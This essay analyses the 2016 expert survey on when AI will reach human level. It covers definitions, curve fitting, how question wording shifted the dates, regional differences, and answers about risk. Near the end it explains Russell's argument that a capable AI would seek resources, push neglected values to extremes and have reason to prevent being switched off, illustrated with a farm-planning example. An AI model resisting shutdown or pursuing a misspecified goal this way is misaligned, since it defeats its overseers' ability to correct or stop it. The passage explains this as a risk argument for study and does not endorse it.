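AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording. Respondents were also told to ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider when HLMI would be feasible, not when it would be adopted. As in the Oxford survey, they had to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

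The new definition drops the vague word "most" and sets a limit on cost, but a single task can now delay HLMI. If machines could do everything except rewire old houses, HLMI would not exist. "Human workers" is still vague, since it could mean the average surgeon or the best one.

In *Some survey results!*, Grace (2017) explained that the team changed the definition partly because they feared people had taken the old one to mean a fairly low level of performance. The Oxford milestone is easier to reach than the new one, so a consistent forecaster can't give it a later date.

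### From three answers to one curve

Half of the people who got the HLMI question gave the number of years until HLMI would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. The other half gave the chance that it would exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. (These periods are from the questionnaire. The paper lists them as 10, 25 and 50 years.) The two formats drew different answers, but both gave three points per person, each pairing a number of years with a probability, and the team treated the points from both formats in the same way.

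They first fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, using the gamma curve, which starts at zero, rises, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers define it, a "shape" that controls how gradually it rises and a "scale" that stretches it along the time axis. For each person, a computer searched for the shape and scale that minimized the sum of the squared gaps between the curve and the three points.

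Suppose someone answers 15 years for a 10% chance of HLMI, 40 years for 50% and 100 years for 90%, which were the median answers in the half of the sample that gave years. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 24 years fits these answers closely. It puts the chance of HLMI within t years at 1 − (1 + t/24) × e^(−t/24), which is 13% at 15 years, 50% at 40 years and 92% at 100 years.

The fit is not always this good, because a curve with two adjustable numbers generally can't pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked the fits in a 2023 repeat of the survey, which used the same method, and found the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the responses. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski also pointed out that nobody had justified the choice of a gamma curve.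 But when he used more flexible curves that matched every answer exactly, the combined forecast hardly changed.

Finally, the team averaged everyone's curves by taking the mean probability for each future year. The resulting aggregate forecast can be quite different from a typical respondent's forecast. The table shows this for three invented people whose curves all have shape 2 and reach a 50% chance after 20, 40 and 200 years.

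| Years from now | Early person | Middle person | Late person | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 21% | 7% | 0.3% | 9% |
| 20 | 50% | 21% | 1% | 24% |
| 40 | 85% | 50% | 5% | 46% |
| 45 | 89% | 56% | 6% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 92% | 21% | 71% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 50% | 83% |

The middle person's forecast reaches 10% after 13 years, 50% after 40 and 90% after 93. The average, which is unlike any of the three people's forecasts, reaches 10% after 11 years, 50% after 45 and 90% only after about 290. It starts to rise sooner because the early person's forecast raises it, and it levels off much later because the late person's forecast lowers it.

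But extreme answers distort the average curve much less than they distort a mean of dates. If the late person's 50% date moves from 200 years to 2,000, the average curve reaches 50% only three years later. Real answers can be just as extreme. According to Adamczewski, the mean answer in the 2023 survey for a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50. The 2016 questionnaire had no box for "never", so anyone who thought HLMI impossible may also have typed a huge number.

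### The dates

The aggregate forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45, or by 2061. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) later used that date for the 2016 forecast.

Other summaries of the same answers give slightly different years. Grace reported a median of 2057 from the people who gave years, apparently counting from 2017, since their median answer was 40 years. Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data by drawing a single curve from the median shape and median scale, and it reached 50% in 2058. All three dates are within four years of each other, so the choice of method makes little difference to the 50% date.

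It matters more at the 10% mark. In the half of the sample that gave years, the median date for a 10% chance was 15 years away. In the half that gave probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within ten years was 1%. So the typical respondent in either half gave HLMI less than a 10% chance of arriving within nine years. The aggregate forecast reaches 10% at nine years only because a minority, like the early person in the table, gave much higher probabilities.

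Grace was surprised that the 50% date was later than in earlier surveys, whose medians ranged from 2035 to 2050, given how much progress machine learning had made since then. The stricter definition made the later date less surprising to her. But the sample had also changed, and there is no way to tell from the survey how much each change contributed.

### Disagreement and the regional gap

The 50% date of 45 years is an average of very different opinions. The paper's main graph includes a random selection of individual curves, some of which rise almost at once while others stay close to zero. The narrow band around the average is a 95% confidence interval for the average itself, not the range of individual opinions. It would be narrow in any large sample, however much people disagreed. Adamczewski calculated that in 2023 a band containing 95% of the individual curves would have covered almost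 the whole graph.

Respondents did not seem to know how far apart their views were. When asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would exist, more than half chose "not much", the lowest of three options. Their forecasts were so spread out that more than half could be near the middle only if "not much" covers a difference of decades. In 2023, 44% chose that option.

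The largest known difference is between regions. The team grouped people by where they had been undergraduates, as a rough guide to where they came from. The average curve reached 50% after 30 years for those who had studied in Asia and after 74 years for those who had studied in North America. The gap was slightly wider between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years). The team also ran a regression, which estimates the effect of each characteristic while holding the others constant. From this, the team estimated that people who had studied in North America gave dates nearly three times as far away as people who had studied in Asia. Given the printed margin of error, the true ratio could be from about 1.9 to 4.3.

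The 2016 respondents' citation counts and seniority had no detectable effect on when they expected HLMI. This is relevant to the earlier dispute, in which both sides appealed to eminent researchers.

Nobody has explained the regional gap. The two groups almost agreed on truck driving, which they expected machines to take over in 10.2 and 10.6 years, so the gap did not reflect a general optimism about machines. Zhang and colleagues found the gap again in 2019, when researchers who had studied in Asia gave dates about half as far away as those who had studied in North America. However, they warned that the result would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of variables they had tested.

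A 2018 survey at three AI conferences, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, suggests the opposite. They grouped people by where they lived rather than where they had studied. In all five of their scenarios, the estimated dates were later for residents of Asia than for residents of North America, though they did not test that difference directly. By 2023, people who had studied in Asia gave dates only 11 years earlier than everyone else combined. The gap has probably shrunk, though this comparison isn't quite the same as Asia against North America.

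The gap also makes the headline date depend on where the respondents came from. About 31% had studied in Asia, 27% in Europe and 25% in North America. If the two conferences had attracted more Americans and fewer Chinese, the 50% date would have been later, even with every individual forecast unchanged. The seven years between the Oxford TOP100 median (2050) and the 2016 median (2057) look unimportant beside a 44-year difference between regions.

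### The 32 milestones

The survey also asked about 32 narrower tasks, which the team called milestones. For these, "feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do the task within a year if it chose to. The aggregate forecast gave 20 of the 32 at least an even chance of being feasible by 2026. The table shows a selection.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance |
| --- | --- |
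| Beat the best humans at the game Angry Birds | 3 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3.6 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.6 |
| Translate about as well as a bilingual amateur | 8 |
| Write a high-school history essay that gets high grades | 9.6 |
| Compose a US Top 40 song | 11.4 |
| Write a New York Times bestseller | 33 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 33.8 |
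| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 43.4 |

These forecasts make the survey easier to check than earlier surveys, because most of the dates fall within about a decade and the tasks are fairly specific. However, each forecast comes from only 24 to 52 people, about half of whom answered in each format.

The last row shows that respondents expected AI to take 43 years to produce publishable mathematics and 45 years to do every task a human worker does, including mathematics. The two forecasts are just about consistent, but they leave only two years for any harder tasks, which is odd unless respondents expected AI to master the hardest tasks at nearly the same time.

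### Was the sample representative?

The paper describes its respondents as a "large, representative sample of AI experts". To test this, the team looked up public information on the respondents and on a random sample of 399 authors who had not replied. They concluded that the differences in citations, seniority, gender and country of origin were small, although their table does not really support that conclusion.

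| | Respondents | Non-respondents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Average years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |
| Women | 5% | 10% |
| Studied in Asia | 31% | 34% |
| Studied in North America | 25% | 22% |

The non-respondents had 65% more citations on average and had been in the field two and a half years longer. A few famous researchers can inflate an average, but the gap remains when the team compares the logarithms of the citation counts, which reduces the influence of those few. On that measure a typical respondent had roughly 365 citations and a typical non-respondent about 600. The differences in citations, seniority and gender are all too large to be likely by chance. Only the regional differences are small. (The table covers 406 respondents, although the paper reports 352 responses. It does not explain the difference, but perhaps some people started the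 survey without finishing it.)

The survey under-represents senior and well-cited researchers. This probably had little effect on the forecast dates, because neither seniority nor citation count predicted them. In the regression, more cited researchers gave slightly earlier dates and more senior researchers gave slightly later ones, but both estimates were weak, and the two effects would partly cancel out. The team's more careful conclusion, that the variables they measured can't have caused a large bias, still holds.

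Interest in the subject is harder to rule out as a source of bias. Of the people asked how much they had thought about when HLMI would arrive, 39% said "a lot" or "a great deal". That seems high for people who write technical papers, but there is no figure for those who did not reply.

Zhang and colleagues' follow-up gives some indirect evidence on whether enthusiasts distorted the 2016 result. In 2019 they wrote to all 352 respondents again, and they could match 49 of the people who answered to their earlier forecasts. People willing to take such a survey twice are presumably more enthusiastic about it than most, so if enthusiasm went with early dates, their 2016 answers should have been earlier than everyone else's. They were slightly later, with a 50% date of 2062 against 2058 for the whole sample. This is only weak evidence against distortion, because 49 people is not many and few of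 those who replied again had studied in Asia, which would itself make the dates later.

Machine learning is also only one part of AI, as the team acknowledged. In 2023 Grace and colleagues added four more publication venues, including general AI conferences, and saw no notable effect on opinion. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did find that forecasts differed by conference, but the respondents who stood out by giving earlier dates were at a conference devoted to human-level AI.

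### Walsh's survey as a cross-check

Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, surveyed researchers outside machine learning in January and February 2017, mainly about jobs. He gave people a list of 70 occupations and asked which ones machines were likely to take over within two decades (Walsh 2017, *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*). His last question was about HLMI, using the Oxford definition. He had guessed that experts who did not work on general intelligence would be more cautious than the Oxford respondents.

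The table compares his medians with those of the other surveys. The years for the 2016 survey were calculated by adding the simple medians of 15, 40 and 100 years to 2017, to match Grace's date.

| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walsh: 200 authors from AI conferences | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: 101 robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| Walsh: 548 readers of a news website | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |
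| 2016 survey | 2032 | 2057 | 2117 |
| Oxford survey, TOP100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Oxford survey, all | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Walsh's survey used the Oxford definition of HLMI, which is much easier to meet than the one Grace's team used. His experts should therefore have given clearly earlier dates than the machine learning researchers, but their dates were a few years later. Grace's team nevertheless called his question "almost identical to ours" and took the similar dates as a sign that their own result applied beyond machine learning.

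Many people in both surveys may have skimmed the definition and given a date for human-level AI as they already imagined it. This seems more likely than AI and robotics experts being more pessimistic than machine learning researchers by just enough to offset the easier definition. If they did skim it, the stricter wording explains little of the difference between the Oxford survey and the 2016 one. Differences in who replied would then matter more, and the order of the questions might too, since Walsh's respondents had just considered 70 occupations one by one.

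The agreement is also less exact than it looks, because Walsh's respondents chose from fixed options (2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" and "never") and he estimated the medians by interpolating between them. The dates of 2061 and 2065 therefore show only that the median expert's answer fell somewhere between 2050 and 2075. The dates for a 90% chance are even less precise, because "after 2100" has no end point and Walsh must have assumed one to arrive at 2109 and 2118. He does not report how many experts he invited, so his response rate is unknown. He kept sending the questionnaire to robotics experts until he had at least 100 replies.

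His third group were readers of The Conversation, a website that publishes articles by academics. The invitation to take the survey came at the end of an article about a program that beat top poker players and about how many jobs machines could take over. Reading it would incline most people to predict early dates. The readers expected HLMI to arrive more than 20 years earlier than the experts did, and thought more of the 70 occupations were at risk. AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey* lists some of the widest differences. For example, 39% of the readers but only 12% of the experts thought machines were likely to take over the work of economists.

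The American public gave an even earlier date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* puts that date at 2026, using the averaging method of the 2016 survey. Americans with computer science or engineering degrees gave somewhat later dates than those without.

Walsh pointed out that the Oxford respondents were closer to his website readers than to his experts. At the 50% mark, the Oxford median was 2040 and the readers' median was 2039. This comparison uses the whole Oxford sample, in which AGI enthusiasts had a lot of weight. The median for the TOP100 group alone was 2050, exactly halfway between Walsh's readers and his AI experts.

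## How the wording of the question changed the dates

When two surveys give different dates, the cause could be the wording or the people surveyed. Grace's team could separate these effects within the 2016 survey because they randomly assigned researchers from the same pool to different versions of the same question. Random groups should hold roughly the same opinions on average, so a large gap between their answers has to come from the wording.

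One difference between the questions was the event respondents were asked to date. Most gave dates for HLMI, which requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group gave dates for "full automation of labor", when it would be possible to build machines that do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

Each group was also split in half by the form of the answer. One half gave years for stated probabilities (a fixed-probabilities question), and the other gave probabilities for stated numbers of years (a fixed-years question). Grace published the simple medians for all four combinations.

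| | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Fixed probabilities** | | |
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| **Fixed years** | | |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |

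The HLMI question should also have ended with 50 years, but AI Impacts explains that a typo changed it to 40. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives 100 years instead of 90 for an even chance of full automation. AI Impacts lists the paper's three figures (50, 100 and 200) under a different question, about the last occupation to be automated, so the paper may have printed the wrong row.

### Every task before every job

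If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every job, so full automation can't come later than HLMI. Yet the aggregate forecast reached a 50% chance after 45 years for HLMI and after 122 years for full automation.

The median chances at 20 years, 10% and 0.01%, differ by a factor of a thousand, as Grace noted. That ratio slightly exaggerates the difference, because it depends on whether people who thought the event practically impossible typed 0.01% or 0%. The 50-year gap between the two median dates is a better measure.

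Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so none gave contradictory answers. But the difference between the two wordings was larger than any known difference between groups of respondents. For researchers who had studied in Asia, the aggregate forecast was 30 years for HLMI and 104 years for full automation. For those who had studied in North America, it was 74 and 169 years. The researchers who had studied in Asia therefore expected the automation of all jobs later than those who had studied in North America expected the automation of all tasks.

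The conflict appears even with a single job. The occupations group also forecast when machines could replace AI researchers. Its median for an even chance was 50 years, ten years later than the other group's median for all tasks. In the fixed-years form, the forecasts were a 10% chance that machines could replace AI researchers within 50 years and a 30% chance of HLMI within 40.

### Possible explanations

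The occupations group had more to think about before they reached the main question. According to the questionnaire that AI Impacts reproduces, they first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Then they had to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, and date that as well. The median for this last occupation was 100 years. Anyone who has just written 100 years for one job can't consistently write less for all of them. (Some people apparently did, since the median for all jobs was 90.)

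Unlike the occupations group, the HLMI group didn't have to look for the hardest task. Machines can't do everything until they can do the hardest task, so looking for it may have led the occupations group to think more carefully about their answers. It may also have just made their answers later, if people felt that each harder question called for a later date. The 2016 data don't show which explanation is right, because everyone who was asked about full automation was asked about specific jobs first.

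Just mentioning jobs doesn't seem to be enough to push the dates much later. The Oxford definition referred to professions, and Walsh's experts answered it just after going through 70 occupations, yet their median dates were 2061 and 2065. But that definition required only "most" professions, and neither survey asked respondents to name the hardest one.

Grace and colleagues, who found the gap again in 2022 and 2023, wrote that they did not know what caused it and listed several other possible causes. One is that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. This difference can't explain much of the gap. Suppose a researcher gives HLMI a 30% chance within 40 years if science continues undisturbed. On the same condition, she must give full automation at least a 30% chance within 50 years. To lower that to the 3% that the occupations group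 gave, she would have to think it at least 90% likely that some disaster will interrupt science. Yet the median respondent in that group gave machines a 91.5% chance of being able to replace retail salespeople within the same 50 years.

Another possible explanation is that people think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". This may be part of the reason, but AI research involves little physical work. When respondents in 2023 named an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often named one in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences. People may also have estimated when employers would adopt machines, although the instructions told them to consider only feasibility. If so, they expected employers to adopt them quickly in some occupations, since their median for truck drivers was ten years.

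The two questions may also not be equivalent. During an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in November 2025, a researcher who worked on a different expert survey, from the Forecasting Research Institute, said that equating tasks with occupations is "reasonably disputed". The argument had started with Yarrow's (2025) post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*. Yarrow granted that people might see a difference once they thought about it, but replied that an occupation is logically just a set of tasks, and that the difference had surprised even the people who ran the survey.

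Yarrow seems to be right about the logic. "Every task" includes deciding what to do next, dealing with colleagues and taking over when something goes wrong, because human workers do these things. The questionnaire's own definition even calls an occupation "the task". It is plausible, though, that respondents had a narrower meaning in mind. In machine learning, a "task" is often a well-defined problem with a data set and a score, and a researcher might expect machines to master all of those long before they could run a hospital ward. In that case both dates are sincere, but the earlier one isn't a forecast of machines that can do everyone's job.

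Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on AI risk at MIRI, drew a harsher conclusion in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He thought the respondents had no real estimates and said whatever seemed socially desirable. He described a conference panel whose eminent members mostly agreed that general AI was very far off. When he asked them to name the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not achieve within two years, there was silence, then two tentative replies.

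Yudkowsky called the two survey questions "slightly different" and did not mention that one of them followed questions about specific jobs, which makes the respondents look more arbitrary than they were. His point about social desirability also fits the data poorly. The answers were confidential, and people trying to sound reassuring would be unlikely to say that machines could probably replace shop assistants in 13.5 years. The claim that respondents had no settled estimate is harder to dismiss, because their answers also changed when they were asked about the same event in different ways.

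### Years or probabilities

Respondents asked when HLMI would have a 50% chance of arriving said 40 years, while those asked for its chance of arriving within 40 years said 30%. Both groups had read the same definition of HLMI, so a difference between tasks and jobs cannot explain the gap.

For several other events, the median year that half the respondents gave for a certain probability was also one of the years for which the other half were asked to give a probability. The table compares the two groups' answers.

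| Event | Within | Chance according to people who gave years | Chance according to people who gave probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can replace truck drivers | 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| Machines can replace retail salespeople | 20 years | 90% | 60% |
| Machines can replace surgeons | 50 years | 90% | 50% |
| Machines can replace AI researchers | 50 years | 50% | 10% |
| HLMI | 40 years | 50% | 30% |
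| Full automation of labor | 50 years | 10% | 3% |

The regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* estimates how the question's wording affected HLMI dates, after allowing for region, seniority, citations and gender. It predicts the logarithm of the number of years, so a coefficient of c multiplies the years by e^c. The coefficient for the fixed-probabilities form is −0.34, and e^−0.34 is 0.71, so people who gave years put HLMI about 29% sooner than people who gave probabilities. If someone who gave probabilities implied an even chance after 50 years, a similar person who gave years would say about 36. The estimate is rough, and given its standard error, the difference could be anywhere from about 1% to 49%. By the same conversion, people who had studied in Europe put HLMI about 1.7 times as many years away as similar people who had studied in Asia.

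The effect is weaker for things that researchers expected soon. For 15 of the survey's 32 narrow milestones, the people who gave years had a median of exactly ten years for a 50% chance. If the form of the question made no difference, the half who gave probabilities would have put these milestones at 50% within ten years. Their median was below 50% for seven, exactly 50% for five and above 50% for three. Each of these medians is noisy because it comes from a couple of dozen people or fewer. Still, the pattern suggests that researchers had fairly stable expectations about the next decade but made up their more distant forecasts on the spot, using the question as a guide.

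A fixed-probabilities question may lead respondents to give early dates because it implies that the event will become 90% likely at some point. Someone who doubts that has no easy way to answer, but can easily enter 0% or 5% when a question asks for a probability. Grace's team had seen the same effect when they tried the questions on paid online workers, so it isn't limited to AI researchers. Earlier forecasting research had also found it but hadn't established which form gives more accurate predictions, so the team gave the two forms equal weight in the aggregate.

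### Extrapolating from each subfield

Instead of asking for a forecast, the team also asked some respondents how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area covered 20% of the distance in six years, it would need another 24 years at the same speed to cover the rest.

The idea came from the economist Robin Hanson, who had been informally asking a similar question of AI experts with at least 20 years in their subfields. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* reports that they typically said their subfields had covered less than a tenth of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years. The median of their answers implies human-level AI in 2392.

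AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* calculated a far earlier median date of 2056 from 107 of the 2016 answers. That is exactly 40 years after the survey, the same as the median answer for HLMI. The match is partly luck, so it doesn't strongly confirm the earlier date. The calculation assumes that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, but half of the subfields would still fall short at that point. HLMI requires every task, so its date would depend on the slowest subfields.

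The result also depends heavily on how long respondents have worked in their area. The answers of the 69 people with less than ten years' experience implied human-level performance by 2044, while those of the eight with at least 20 years implied 2162. Seniority made no detectable difference to the direct forecasts. AI Impacts suggests that progress may have sped up, so that veterans were averaging over slow early years, or that newcomers may overrate recent advances. Two thirds of respondents thought that progress in their area had accelerated, and if it keeps accelerating, all these dates are too late.

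But the arithmetic alone could produce the same pattern. If everyone answered 15%, whatever their experience, the answer would imply 28 more years for someone with five years in the field and 142 for someone with 25. Counted from 2016, the actual medians for newcomers and veterans were 28 and 146 years. Perhaps people named a smallish fraction that felt right, and the dates differed because their careers differed in length.

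### What this means for "experts expect AI by" a certain year

The Oxford survey used only the fixed-probabilities form, which produced the earlier dates in the 2016 survey. Grace therefore compared it with the 2016 median from the same form, 2057, rather than with the aggregate. If the Oxford respondents were as sensitive to the form as the 2016 ones, a fixed-years question would have put their dates about 1.4 times as far away. The overall median for an even chance would move from 2040 to about 2051, and the median of the most-cited researchers from 2050 to about 2065. These figures are rough because the ratio is so uncertain. Yarrow pointed out that, in such surveys generally, nobody can tell how much the wording mattered from the answers to one wording. This is also true of Etzioni's poll.

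Four dates from the 2016 survey could complete the sentence "experts expect AI to outperform people at everything by". For HLMI, the median answer to the fixed-probabilities question was 2056 and the aggregate was 2061. For full automation, the median answer to the same type of question was 2106 and the aggregate was in the late 2130s. All four correctly report what the same pool of researchers answered, but readers rarely see the dates for full automation. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 repeat of the survey, and seven gave a date for at least one of the two events. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and the other gave both.

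He proposed giving the two questions equal weight in a single forecast. With the 2023 answers, that forecast reached 50% in 2073, between 2047 for HLMI and 2110 for full automation. This would stop people from choosing the date they prefer. But by definition full automation can't arrive decades after HLMI, so at least one set of answers is badly wrong, and averaging them doesn't show which. He also noted that a purist might call expert opinion on the timing "undefined or unstable" instead of giving it a date.

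Readers could make a similar mistake with the paper's timeline, because it mixes answers to the different kinds of question. The entry for AI research refers to a job, "AI researcher", while the one for mathematical research refers to a narrow task, proving publishable theorems. AI research appears decades later, but that doesn't necessarily mean the respondents thought their own field much harder. Grace warned that a question about the job of mathematician would probably have produced a later date too.

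The wording of the question affected the dates for the four jobs more than their order. Whether people gave years or probabilities, they expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers first, then retail salespeople, then surgeons and finally AI researchers.

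## What the 2016 survey found about risk, and how both sides read it

Dafoe and Russell had criticised Etzioni for asking AI researchers only about dates. The 2016 survey, which Dafoe helped run, also included questions about what would follow HLMI. Respondents judged whether its effects on humanity would be good or bad, how suddenly progress would speed up, whether Russell had identified an important problem in one of his arguments, and whether society should prioritise safety research more. Their answers were mixed enough for both sides of the dispute to quote them.

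### Good and bad outcomes

The question about outcomes, which AI Impacts reproduces, was similar to the Oxford survey's. Respondents again assumed that HLMI would exist and divided 100% among five outcomes. The median answers were 20% for "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)", 25% for "on balance good", 20% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 5% for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

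These medians add up to only 80% because Grace's team took the median for each outcome separately, and the middle answers may come from different people. Three hypothetical respondents who each gave answers totaling 100% could produce exactly the same medians.

| | Optimist | Fence-sitter | Worrier | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good | 60% | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
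| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 10% | 25% | 22% |
| More or less neutral | 5% | 50% | 20% | 20% | 25% |
| On balance bad | 5% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 12% |
| Extremely bad | 0% | 5% | 30% | 5% | 12% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% (before rounding) |

In the real survey, too, the five means must have added up to 100%, which is 20 points more than the sum of the medians. The table in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives only medians, so it doesn't show how those 20 points were divided among the outcomes. The mean for "extremely bad" was probably higher than its 5% median, since nobody could answer less than 0% but a worried minority could answer far more than 5%.

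A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave "extremely bad" a chance of 5% or more, and at least half gave it 5% or less. It doesn't mean that 5% of researchers expected a catastrophe, and it doesn't show how far above 5% the higher estimates were. When the team repeated the survey in 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave outcomes as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. The 2016 figure also can't show that worry had fallen since the Oxford survey, because the Oxford figures, 18% for all respondents and 8% for the TOP100, were means.

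The survey gave extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a later reply to critics of the survey series, Grace listed this wording as a weakness. Some respondents had mentioned other disasters in their comments, and she thought literal extinction might account for only a small part of the probability. The answers therefore don't support a headline about a 5% chance of human extinction.

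Grace had raised another doubt when she published the results in June 2017. She found it notable that scientists gave a project they knew a 5% chance of ending about that badly, but added that this could turn out to be "misuse of small probabilities". People who rarely work with probabilities may write 5% when they just mean "very unlikely". An experiment by Karger and colleagues, described in the *FAQ*, is a reason to take this doubt seriously. When they showed people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than when asked the usual way.

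Grace replied that someone who meant 0.0001% would enter 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. This is a good argument against the 5% being wrong by a factor of thousands, but smaller errors are still likely. People dividing up 100 points tend to use round numbers, so a respondent who thought the true figure was 1% or 2% could easily have put 5%. The median is better evidence that the typical respondent would not rule out a catastrophe than that they thought its chance was 5%.

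Critics also suspected that people who were already worried were more likely to answer. Grace tested this in 2023 by looking only at respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of power, was 5%, the same as for all respondents. Committed activists therefore didn't produce the 2023 figure, and probably didn't produce the 2016 one either. But the result also gives a reason to doubt the figure as a forecast, because people who had barely considered the question gave the same answer.

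### Superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

Grace's team asked three questions about an intelligence explosion. Two were about the chance of a particular change within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The table gives the median answers.

| Change after HLMI | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" | 10% | 50% |
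| A dramatic rise, such as tenfold, in the rate of global technological improvement | 20% | 80% |

Opinions varied widely. The middle half of the two-year answers ranged from 1% to 25% for vastly better machines and from 5% to 50% for faster technological improvement.

The first row resembles the Oxford survey's TOP100 medians, which were 5% and 50%. But in the 2016 question, "vastly better" meant "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". HLMI is by definition already better than people at every task, so a steep fall in its running costs would meet that description even if the machines became no cleverer. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* leaves out cost when it reports the 10%. A respondent who had noticed that lower costs were sufficient would have given a lower number for superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

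In the third question, respondents rated how likely it was that an argument about AI progress was broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that this feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Twelve percent of respondents answered "quite likely" (81–100%), 17% "likely", 21% "about even", 24% "unlikely" and 26% "quite unlikely" (0–20%).

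On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander split the middle group in two and estimated that about 40% thought the argument more likely right than wrong. He couldn't see why the same researchers gave a median chance of only 10% to vastly better machines within two years of HLMI, and suggested that some might not know what "intelligence explosion" meant. But the wording AI Impacts reproduces doesn't contain that phrase, and the two questions are about different events. The argument is only that a feedback loop "could" speed up technology within five years if machines do nearly all the research. Someone can accept that and still doubt that vastly better machines will follow HLMI within two years.

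The answers to a separate question suggest how strong the feedback would have to be. The team asked 71 respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much researcher effort, and the median answer was 30% less. That roughly fits a rule in which progress grows with the square root of effort, so that half the effort gives 71% of the progress. Under that rule, progress ten times as fast would take a hundred times the effort. One question about halving can't establish such a rule, but it helps show what the two sides disagree about. Machines that could do research and were cheap to copy might supply a hundred times the effort, and the argument depends on whether they could do so within five years and without running short of something else, such as computing power.

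### Stuart Russell's argument

Respondents also read a shortened version of an argument that Russell had made in an online discussion called *The Myth of AI*. He placed the danger in the ability to make high-quality decisions, not in "spooky emergent consciousness". Such decisions serve whatever goal the machine has, and that goal may not match human values, which are very difficult to pin down. He also argued that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to gain resources, because both help it to complete its task. If a system optimises a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values.

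A simple example is a program that manages 100 hectares of land. It chooses how many hectares to plant with wheat (w) and how many to leave as forest (f), where w + f = 100. Each hectare of wheat yields five tonnes, and the program's goal is to maximise the harvest, 5w, which depends on only one of the two variables. The program sets f to zero, because each hectare of forest reduces the harvest by five tonnes.

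Suppose the owners also value the forest, especially the first few hectares, and their real satisfaction is 5w + 60√f. They would do best with 64 hectares of wheat and 36 of forest, which gives 320 + 360 = 680. The program's plan is worth only 500 to them, although it is optimal by the program's own standard.

The owners could add the forest to the goal, but if they forgot the river, the program might drain it for irrigation. Russell's first point matters here because people find it hard to list everything they care about. His word "often" also matters, because neglected variables go to extremes when they compete with the goal for something, such as land. The colour of the barn has no effect on the harvest, so the program has no reason to change it. A program can't harvest more wheat once someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable one would have a reason to prevent that.

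The team asked three questions about the argument.

| Question | Answers |
| --- | --- |
| Does it point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%, not important 19%, moderately important 31%, very important 34%, among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is work on the problem today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%, less 41%, as valuable 28%, more 7%, much more 1.4% |
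| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 7%, easier 19%, as hard 42%, harder 23%, much harder 10% |

70% of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, and only 11% denied that it was real. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* prints the fourth option as "an important problem", which slightly understates the support. According to AI Impacts, the option was "a very important problem", so 39% chose "very important" or higher. Yet 63% thought work on the problem was less valuable than work on other problems in AI, and only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

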